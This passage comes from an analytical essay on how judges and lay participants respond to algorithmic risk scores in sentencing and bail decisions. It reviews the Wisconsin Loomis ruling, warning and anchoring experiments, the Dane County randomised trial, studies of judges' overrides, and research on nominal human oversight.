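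Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether his scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores described a group rather than him as an individual and took gender into account.

The court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and check the COMPAS report's 21 questions and answers about his record. That check would let a defendant catch a wrong entry, such as an arrest that never happened, but not a badly chosen weight. The court accepted group data as long as the score was not the deciding factor. It also held that including gender made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

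Judges in Wisconsin may therefore consider COMPAS scores, within limits:

- They may not use a score to determine whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be.
- A score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.
- They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

These limits are hard to reconcile with one use the court approved, diverting low-risk offenders from prison. If a judge diverts one offender because of a low score and imprisons a similar one with a high score, the scores have determined who goes to prison.

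The court also required a written advisement with any presentence report that contains COMPAS scores. Besides the limits, it has to include five cautions:

- The developer has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool classifies too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
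- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack insisted that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. An appeal court would probably struggle to tell the difference, because giving a score any weight can change a sentence. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe even though the lawyers at oral argument could answer few questions about how COMPAS works.

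### The judge's assurance

The Supreme Court concluded that the trial judge had given the scores little or no weight. It relied partly on the judge's later statement that the sentence would have been exactly the same without them. But the judge had seen the scores before choosing the sentence, so there was no earlier decision to compare it with.

The judge also said the scores had reinforced what Loomis's history already suggested. The judge may therefore have counted the same history twice, since COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, according to the opinion.

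*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the court had little evidence that human oversight would solve the problems it had identified. The criticism seems fair, because the opinion cites research on how accurate COMPAS is but no test of whether judges who read such cautions use the scores any better.

### Whether the warning works

The court wanted the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but they contain no figures. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk of minority offenders does not learn by how much, or whether the problem affects the defendant being sentenced, so the easiest response is to trust every score a little less.

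That improves predictions only if the judge was giving the scores too much weight. In the earlier example of a person and a more accurate tool, cutting the weight on the score from 0.50 to 0.33 makes the person's predictions worse. A warning that worsened judges' predictions could still be useful at sentencing if it reminded them that risk is only one consideration.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. Their participants, 878 American lay people with jury experience, judged 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

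The researchers then varied the procedure to see whether a better warning would help:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Put the warning in accessible language | Essentially the same |
| Also tell participants that the tool's accuracy is low | Essentially the same |
| Show the prediction straight away, with no earlier decision | Bail decisions still unaffected |
| Include more cases of violent crime | Essentially the same |
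| Give feedback and pay for correct answers | Small effect, only weakly significant |
| Add strong graphical warnings to the feedback and payment | Participants followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

So the court's warning changed people's estimates of risk without improving their decisions. This is possible because a yes-or-no decision can stay the same even when the estimated risk changes.

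The only version that clearly reduced reliance on the advice did so in the wrong cases. This result calls for some caution because the researchers tried several versions and combined the graphical warnings with feedback and payment. In Green and Chen's bail experiment, feedback alone removed nearly all the benefit of the score.

Vaccaro's experiment with real COMPAS scores also included a one-sentence warning based on the court's caution about minority offenders. Participants who saw it were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those who saw only the scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.149). When Vaccaro asked how they had used the scores, participants did not mention the warning. They may have skimmed it, as people often do with disclaimers.

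Neither experiment tested judges. Legal training might make judges take a warning from a higher court more seriously, but a judge who sees the same warning in every presentence report may soon stop reading it.

### Answering before seeing the score

Another approach is to have people form their own view before seeing the score, so that the score cannot anchor it. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 531 online participants, who each assessed 40 offenders from Pennsylvania. Participants estimated each offender's chance of being rearrested within three years and predicted whether it had happened. They earned a bonus for accuracy on both.

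The first 14 cases were practice, with feedback but no score. In the next 25, about half of the participants saw the offender's profile and the tool's percentage together. The others answered from the profile alone, then saw the percentage and could revise both answers.

| | Saw the score straight away | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between first estimate and score | – | 18.8 points |
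| Average distance between final estimate and score | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Final yes-or-no answer differed from the tool's | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Final yes-or-no answer was correct | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Average time for all 40 offenders | 11.4 minutes | 14.9 minutes |

Participants who answered before seeing the score ended up closer to it than those who saw it straight away, which is the opposite of the effect expected from anchoring. Assuming both groups' unaided estimates would have been equally far from the score, seeing it straight away reduced the distance by about 14%, and seeing it after answering reduced it by about 29%.

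The difference is probably real, even though the researchers treated every prediction as independent. Even if participants' average distances from the score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between the groups would be more than three standard errors.

Answering before seeing the score did not make the yes-or-no predictions more accurate, and both groups did poorly. Since 42% of the offenders were rearrested, someone who answered "no" every time would have been right 58% of the time. The tool was right about 66% of the time.

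Green and Chen found a small gain from answering before seeing the score, which doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Fogliato and colleagues. Green and Chen rewarded people for giving percentages close to the outcome, while Fogliato and colleagues compared yes-or-no accuracy, error rates and the AUC. Estimates can move a few points closer to a good score without changing any of these measures much.

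The experiment also failed to reproduce Green and Chen's finding that people respond differently to scores for Black and white defendants.

### Anchoring or attachment

In this direct comparison, people who recorded an answer before seeing the score followed the advice more. In separate experiments, people who answered first had tended to follow it less, which seemed to suggest that answering first could leave people attached to their own guess instead of swayed by the score.

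Participants who answered before seeing the score had an average weight of advice of 0.37, which looks low given that the tool was more accurate than they were. Attachment to a recorded answer cannot be the main reason, because participants who had not recorded one stayed even further from the score. Both groups seem to have preferred their own reading of the profile.

It is unclear why answering first brought people closer to the score. Participants who answered first saw the score on its own, after finishing with the profile, and then had to answer again. This may have drawn their attention to the score or suggested that the researchers expected them to change their answer. Participants who saw everything together could easily skim past the score.

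The result therefore doesn't rule out anchoring. Seeing the score first may move people's answers toward it, but being asked to reconsider may have a larger effect in the same direction. The experiment measured only the overall difference. Researchers could separate these effects by adding a group that sees the score first, answers, and is then asked to reconsider with the score still visible.

A judge's first answer might also be harder to change than an online participant's. A judge who announces a provisional sentence in open court has a reputation for consistency to protect, so a private note would probably create less attachment. If the trial judge in *Loomis* had written such a note before opening the COMPAS report, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could also have compared it with the final sentence instead of relying on the judge's own account.

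Participants took only 9.4 extra seconds on average to revise an answer, although a judge choosing a sentence would presumably need longer.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) propose a system in which a person makes a prediction first, and the algorithm then shows its advice only when the advice is likely to help. In principle, this lets the system adapt to each case, which a general warning cannot do. But the system has to estimate when the person is likely to be wrong, and it could treat a judge's well-founded concern as an error if the concern rests on facts that only the judge knows.

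### Ten seconds per offender

Participants in the Pennsylvania experiment spent an average of 15 seconds on each assessment, and half of the assessments took 10 seconds or less. Total survey times would not have revealed this, because many participants took long breaks. Fogliato and colleagues make a rough estimate from published completion times that people in earlier experiments may also have spent less than 15 seconds on each defendant.

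Spending longer did not clearly help. Participants who spent more time on the whole survey were somewhat more accurate, but mainly because a few people rushed and did very badly. Correct predictions took no longer on average than wrong ones.

Such quick judgments are a poor model of a contested sentencing hearing. They more closely resemble decisions on a crowded bail docket, although even there a judge usually has minutes and can ask questions. If people barely read the profile, the experiment also can't show how they would weigh a score against facts they had considered carefully.

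### Predicting rearrest and choosing jail

The Pennsylvania data included the real sentences, so the researchers could compare participants' predictions with judges' decisions about the same kinds of offenders. The state's guidelines rate the gravity of each offence. With prior record held constant, each step up in gravity raised the odds of a judge choosing incarceration by 63%, but the odds of a participant predicting rearrest by only 5%.

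Judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, yet the rearrest rates were almost the same, at 47% and 45%. Risk cannot explain such a large gap in incarceration rates, so the judges were presumably punishing the more serious offence more severely, as the guidelines recommend.

A judge who imprisons a low-scoring offender for a serious crime may therefore accept the score completely. Counting that sentence as a rejection of the tool would understate how much the judge trusts it. Similarly, a judge who imprisons a high-scoring offender may be responding only to the crime.

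Even yes-or-no predictions did not follow directly from participants' estimates of risk. When participants put an offender's risk below 50%, they predicted rearrest 26% of the time, although this lowered their expected bonus. Only about a third of participants consistently predicted rearrest above 50% and no rearrest below it. Researchers who ask only for percentages and convert them into yes-or-no answers will therefore get some of those answers wrong.

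### Percentages, categories and recommendations

The format of a score can change how people respond even if the underlying prediction is the same. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Scurich and John as evidence that format can change decisions as well as predictions. The main experiments on reoffending used different formats, but most did not compare them directly. Green and Chen, Vaccaro, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not test scores shown as frequencies, such as "30 out of 100 similar defendants".

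Comparing experiments gives some idea of how seeing a percentage, rather than a yes-or-no prediction, affects people's decisions. Fogliato and colleagues' participants, who saw only a percentage, changed their yes-or-no answer in 10.2% of cases, but their agreement with the tool's yes-or-no prediction rose by only 3.7 percentage points, which implies that about a third of the changes were away from the tool's prediction. Among Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants, who saw the yes-or-no prediction itself, only 13% of changes were away from it.

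Some of those apparent rejections may have been reliance on the score. Suppose a participant first estimates 20% and answers "no", then sees a score of 45%, raises the estimate to 35% and switches to "yes". The participant has moved toward the score, but the switch looks like a rejection because 45% is below the tool's 50% cut-off, which makes its prediction "no".

Risk categories cause a different problem because readers have to guess what they mean. In McPhee and colleagues' experiment, court staff put the risk of an adolescent labelled high risk at 51% on average, but their answers varied enormously. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant's risk is 15% and gives the score a sensible weight of 0.5. If "high" means 20% for that tool, the judge's estimate should rise to 17.5%, but a judge who thinks it means 51% will end up at 33%. This looks like over-reliance, but the mistake is in reading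 the label. Printing the percentage next to the label would correct that mistake more directly than a warning to trust the tool less.

Unlike either format, a recommendation also suggests what to do about the risk. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reports that adding recommendations changed Kentucky judges' bail decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Courts that want judges to decide for themselves how much weight to give risk could therefore show the score without a recommendation.

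### When human review is only nominal

Courts and agencies may have little incentive to check whether human review works, because even very little of it seems to reassure the public. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

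People considered decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than decisions by a human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated this gap, even when the reviewer's scrutiny was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partially among Black liberals.

Human review can be valuable even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it makes someone accountable for the decision and gives the defendant a person to address. But participants' ratings did not change with how closely the reviewer looked at the case, so public confidence is not evidence of a proper review. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight will make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

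Counting overrides is not enough to detect over-reliance. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tools miss. A reviewer could match that rate by overriding every tenth score without opening the file. It would be better evidence of careful review if reviewers overrode scores mainly when the file contained something relevant that the tool did not use, or when someone had entered a fact incorrectly. Courts could test this by occasionally giving judges practice cases with a planted error and checking how many errors they catch.

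## What judges do with risk scores in real courts

Court records can show whether the patterns from simulated cases also appear when judges decide real ones. But the records omit the judge's own estimate of the risk, and they can't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Observational studies also have to separate the effect of a score from everything else that changed when a court adopted it. A trial in Wisconsin avoided this problem by withholding the score from the judge in a random half of cases.

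### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner holds the first hearing soon after an arrest. The commissioner can choose a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the person must deposit before release. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write that, to their knowledge, it is the first randomised trial of how modern risk scores affect judges' decisions.

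Court staff calculated the PSA for every case. They gave the commissioner the scores and a recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit, and withheld both if it ended in an odd digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose which cases came with a score. In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could hear from the lawyers about the arrest and the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

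The recommendation was a signature bond if both six-point scores were 4 or lower and there was no violence flag. It was a large cash bail if there was a flag or either score was 6, and a small cash bail otherwise. A violence flag alone therefore triggered the harshest recommendation, although the flag was the PSA's weakest predictor in New Mexico.

### Why 70% agreement is not 70% reliance

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Their counts give these rates:

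| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the commissioner could see it and 69.9% of the time when the commissioner could not. Only the difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is evidence that the recommendation influenced decisions. The recommendations and the decisions were based on much the same criminal record, and some agreement would also occur by chance. If cash bail made up 25% of one set of choices and 36% of the other, the two would match 57% of the time even if they were unrelated.

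Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. But in Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, 70% is how often judges' decisions matched recommendations they had not seen.

Showing court officials the recommendation reduced their disagreement with it from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, a fall of about 19%. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, lay people's disagreements with a computer program fell by 20% after they saw its predictions. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the results don't suggest that the officials were much more or less deferential than the public.

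Imai and colleagues concluded from the interim data that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions. The totals support this, with exactly 705 signature bonds in each group, because two opposite changes cancelled out. Cash bail became more common when the tool recommended it and less common when it did not, although the second change could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). Skeem and colleagues also found opposite effects that were not visible in the averages when they gave judges vignettes about a poor and an affluent defendant.

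*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) confirms with the full data that the PSA changed decisions, with modest but statistically significant shifts toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Most of the others affected had to pay bail of $500 or less.

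This resembles the pattern in Green and Chen's online bail experiment and leaves open the same question of whether the score changed the commissioners' estimates of risk or how much weight they gave that risk.

### Whether the decisions improved

A commissioner can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would have complied without it. Researchers can't count errors of the second kind because they never see how people who had to post cash would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues still found a way to compare the groups.

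Let c be the share of all defendants who would comply if they received a signature bond. Some of them receive one and the rest have to post cash, so:

needless cash bail = c − share who received a signature bond and complied

Nobody knows c, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. It therefore drops out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's:

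change in errors = change in share (signature bond, violated) − change in share (signature bond, complied)

In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, showing the score lowered the first share from 22.4% to 21.3% and raised the second from 52.4% to 53.1%, so errors fell by just under two percentage points. That simple estimate has a margin of error of about seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

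The score changed so few decisions that the trial would probably have found no effect on errors however well the commissioner used it. Suppose the score brought 5.6% of decisions into line with the recommendation and 60% of those changes were correct. Errors would fall by 5.6 × (0.60 − 0.40), or about 1.1 percentage points, which is too little for a trial of this size to detect. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether the commissioner gave the score too much or too little weight.

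Following every recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the commissioner, because it would have led to substantially more needless cash bail and more errors overall for new violent crime. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that unaided decisions were clearly preferable if a needless cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who fails to appear. The problem lies partly in the cut-offs, since the county could have made the recommendations more lenient without changing how the PSA ranks defendants.

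The final report found no effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness. Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons but are not certain of either. One is that bail made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would break the rules under a lenient bail decision but not under a stricter one. If so, even perfect predictions could not have prevented much misconduct.

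The other is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with different scores missed court dates at surprisingly similar rates. By the accuracy standard, a score that predicts poorly deserves little weight, so a shift of 13 percentage points in signature bonds could reflect over-reliance, even though the researchers call it modest. The evidence doesn't settle this, because the comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail, and the commissioners' own predictions may have been no better than the score.

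### When the trial itself changes the judge

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the design of such a trial can change how much a judge responds to the score. Judges try to be consistent, so a judge who has the score in only half of cases may ignore it entirely to treat everyone alike. This would violate the usual analysis's assumption that showing a score in one case has no effect on decisions in other cases.

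In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge follows the tool only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half of cases would find no effect, yet the same judge would follow every recommendation once the court provided the score in every case. Raji and Liu also model judges who become less responsive to the tool as they see it make more high-risk predictions or more mistakes.

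A judge might also learn the tool's logic from the cases with a score and apply it to the cases without one. That would raise agreement with the tool in those cases and make the score's influence look smaller than it is.

Raji and Liu simulated the effects of these models using the Dane County data, but they did not show that anyone there behaved as the models describe. Researchers could test this by giving different judges the score in different shares of their cases. Most of the online experiments avoid the problem because each participant sees scores for all defendants or for none.

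Raji and Liu also say that only one judge took part in the trial that Imai and colleagues analysed, but the summary of the final report refers to commissioners in the plural. If the interim results cover only one judge, random assignment makes them good evidence about that judge's decisions, but they are poor evidence about how judges in general behave.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

An override could reflect good judgment or a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to find out which was more common in a large mid-Atlantic city that began providing risk scores in the mid-2000s. By law, bail judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so blame and mercy are not valid reasons to depart from the score. This makes the city a good place to apply the accuracy standard.

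Judges may override the tool because they want to release more people than it recommends, or because they disagree with it about who is risky. To isolate the disagreement, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

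Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could extrapolate from comparable defendants who had appeared before more lenient judges. The conclusion depends heavily on this extrapolation, because without it the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. But several ways of extrapolating gave similar answers.

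On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so only about six did better than the algorithm.

The better judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. The other judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors that predicted a lot. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they put far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put far more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

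Most of these judges therefore under-relied on the algorithm and would have predicted better by following it more often. Yet release rates fell sharply where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The tool groups detailed point totals into scores from 1 to 6, so two defendants with almost the same points can get different scores and opposite recommendations. The same group of judges could give too much weight to a small difference at the cut-off and still reject good advice elsewhere.

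These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where following every recommendation would have been worse than the commissioner's own decisions, but the studies differ in their tools, courts and comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested recommendations based on the county's cut-offs, which called for cash bail more often than the commissioner did. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still give bad advice if the cut-off is too strict.

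### A recommendation that added no new prediction

A change in Kentucky law let Albright study recommendations separately from predictions. In early 2011, pretrial officers telephoned judges within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival at the jail. They described the case and could mention a risk level of low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The formula for calculating risk did not change. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

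Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

The estimate of 30% to 40% applies to borderline cases. The tool labelled defendants with 14 or more points as high risk. Before the law, defendants just below that line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase would be the effect of the recommendation if judges had always used the risk levels, but Albright estimates that they used them in only about 80% of cases before the law required it. Allowing for this, the recommendation increased the share of borderline defendants released without money bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, on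 a base of 16%.

Judges also became more lenient toward people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Judges would have learned almost nothing new about these defendants from a "low risk" label, so better prediction probably doesn't explain the change.

Albright's explanation is that judges could deflect blame for a release by pointing out that the legislature had recommended it. Albright cites reporting that New York judges routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to.

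The Kentucky data fit this account but don't prove it. Albright contrasts it with the theory that recommendations only convey predictions, under which decisions wouldn't change. Even with that theory ruled out, judges may have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to accept the advice than to give a reason for rejecting it.

Whether the judges over-relied on the recommendation depends on which explanation is right. A recommendation that contains no new prediction deserves no extra weight as evidence of risk. But the legislature was also telling judges how lenient it wanted them to be, and following that guidance could be a proper response to the law. It would be over-reliance if a judge had good reason to think a defendant was dangerous and released them anyway because someone else would take the blame. Judges still set money bail or ordered detention for more than half of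 the defendants the recommendation covered, so they were not following it blindly.

### Influence that fades

The effect of a new risk assessment tool can disappear quickly. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) studied Travis County, Texas, which introduced risk assessment on a single day. They compared cases from before and after that day and found a 6.5% increase in bonds that required no money and an 8.5% fall in pretrial detention, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

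Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied it in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges often departed from the tool's advice, and its influence declined over time. A defendant's age, employment and marital status were associated with more lenient departures, while Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than others for whom the tool gave the same advice.

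Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned some of them because of real dangers that the tool missed, the increase in reoffending would be larger.

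The results from Texas and Virginia suggest that automation bias weakens as judges get used to a tool, though it might be expected to grow as they stop checking it. The results don't show that judges ended up using the scores properly, because ignoring a useful score is also a mistake. Judges may have found the advice unhelpful, or returned to their old habits once the policy was no longer new.

Other evidence suggests that courts can adopt a tool without judges using it much. Albright cites ethnographic research on a "decoupling" between how people expect algorithms to be used and what happens in practice. This research includes Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a recidivism tool. Some of the PSA judges whom Yacoby and colleagues interviewed described the same decoupling. Shang reports that judges in New York City also depart from the recommendations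 inconsistently across races.

### Does the court evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most a very modest effect, and that the evidence doesn't suggest judges over-rely on them or treat them as mental shortcuts. They base this mainly on the Dane County trial, the high rate of overrides and the tools' declining influence in Virginia.

The decline in Virginia is the best evidence here, at least against the idea that judges rely more on a tool over time. The Dane County result is less helpful because a trial that finds no change in errors cannot show how much weight judges should have given the score. A high override rate doesn't rule out over-reliance either, and in the mid-Atlantic city most judges who overrode the algorithm did so in the wrong cases.

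Albright's study, which the review does not discuss, is evidence against the claim that the effects are very modest. A rise of 15 percentage points from 31% is large, even if part of it came from judges hearing the risk levels more often. The study is weaker evidence against the claim about over-reliance, because the judges may have been following the legislature's policy.

Even some of the evidence in the review suggests larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), covering 22 studies, found small reductions in incarceration. But the combined odds ratio was 0.63, which would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%, a substantial change. The estimate is unreliable, however, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

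So the review is right that court studies have not shown general over-reliance, but few of them could have detected it. Of the studies described here, only the one by Angelova and colleagues compares individual judges' overrides with a clear standard of accuracy, and it covers a single city.

### What simulated cases leave out

The average response in Dane County was similar in size and direction to what researchers had found with online participants. But the simulations omit several features of a real court, which do not all influence judges in the same direction.

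A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face public blame, while nobody can prove that a person in jail would have behaved well if released. Elected judges have even more reason to worry about this. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Those calls came partly because the bail was inconsistent with a risk assessment. Participants in simulations don't face this kind of blame, so simulations probably understate the influence of explicit recommendations, especially recommendations to detain.

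Repetition may work in the opposite direction. Most experiments last less than an hour and measure how people respond to an unfamiliar score. Travis County's experience suggests that this first response can be a poor guide to what judges do a few months later. Judges also hear about some of their failures, and a single shocking case may influence them more than hundreds of uneventful releases. Unlike courts, most experiments give feedback after every case or not at all.

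In a real hearing, unlike in a written vignette, the lawyers can use the score too. The prosecution and defence in Dane County received the PSA whenever the commissioner did, so a high score may have led prosecutors to ask for higher bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges appeared to rely almost entirely on prosecutors' recommendations when setting bail. Some of the score's influence could therefore come through the prosecutor, even if the judge barely looks at it. A defence lawyer can also point out what the score misses.

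Finally, a judge sees a real defendant, and so has more information that the score lacks. This gives the judge more good reasons to override the score, but also more distractions. Short written profiles provide almost none of either. The results from the mid-Atlantic city suggest that a few judges benefit from the extra information and most do not.

Researchers could test most directly whether simulations reflect real decisions by giving simulated cases to judges whose real decisions are already on record. Angelova and colleagues came close when they surveyed the judges in their study, whose answers broadly matched their behaviour in court. If the judges who followed scores most closely in simulated cases also did so in court, researchers could put more trust in simulations. They could then include deliberately wrong scores in the simulated cases, which would be unethical in a real hearing.
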